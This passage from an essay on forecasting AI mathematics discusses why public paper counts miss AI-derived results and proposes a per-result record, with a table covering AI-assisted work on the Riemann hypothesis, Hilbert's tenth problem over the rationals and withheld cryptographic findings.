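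A count based on arXiv also misses work that people post elsewhere, such as OpenAI's October manuscripts and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the most important AI results of the year would barely have affected the count.

Proofs in private chats leave even less evidence. A student might ask a model for a lemma, get a correct proof and drop the project. A company might test a model on hundreds of open problems and keep the answers private for use in later tests. AI companies could publish rough totals without revealing anyone's conversations, but they would need a reliable way to tell new theorems from homework. Most chats also contain no Lean code to check.

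Mathematicians won't necessarily report their work better as they use AI more. Several colleagues have told Litt that they no longer discuss work in progress, because someone else might use a model to finish the paper from a few key ideas and claim the result. If this habit spreads, people will learn less from public counts about how mathematicians get their results, even as the number of papers grows.

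### A record for each result

A forecaster can avoid choosing one rule forever by keeping a short record of each result and applying whatever rule a question needs. Five entries cover most of what matters: availability, the check it has passed, significance, the human share of the work, and the denominator. These are examples for three results from the fall of 2026:

| | Riemann hypothesis | Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals | Withheld cryptographic weaknesses |
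|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Lean code and a four-page note, public since 20 November | Manuscript, public since 6 October, plus two others it depends on | Announced on 5 December, with no methods or algorithm names |
| Check passed | Lean certificate, several checkers, statement vetted in advance | No full check of OpenAI's proof known by 19 November; Bhargava and Burungale have since proved a stronger theorem | British agency calls the discovery valid; no public review |
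| Significance before the result | Millennium Prize problem | Major open problem | Unknown to outsiders |
| Human share | Alpöge chose the approach and guided the early work; Claude did most of the rest | No human author named; OpenAI says most of the release came from single prompts | Unknown |
| Denominator | Unknown | About 4,000 problems attempted | Unknown |

Each problem should have one row, however many papers address it. The three proofs of Feige's conjecture would share a row, with a note that two groups disclosed AI use. This removes any benefit from splitting a paper and keeps duplicate proofs from looking like separate advances. It also helps to record a problem's significance before a proof appears, or at least to base it on what mathematicians had said by then.

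Recording a missing figure as "unknown" is useful because a forecaster who fills the gap with a guess may later forget that it was a guess. For example, the denominator for the Riemann hypothesis is unknown, and it matters a great deal to someone estimating how many of the remaining Millennium problems will be solved next year.

A record of a proof should list separately the reported date of discovery, the date the proof became public, and the date it passed each check. A forecaster can then use the same record to score a Metaculus question by the date of journal publication and a Manifold question by the date of release. The entries should change as evidence arrives, as the entry for Hilbert's tenth problem did when Bhargava and Burungale proved their stronger theorem.
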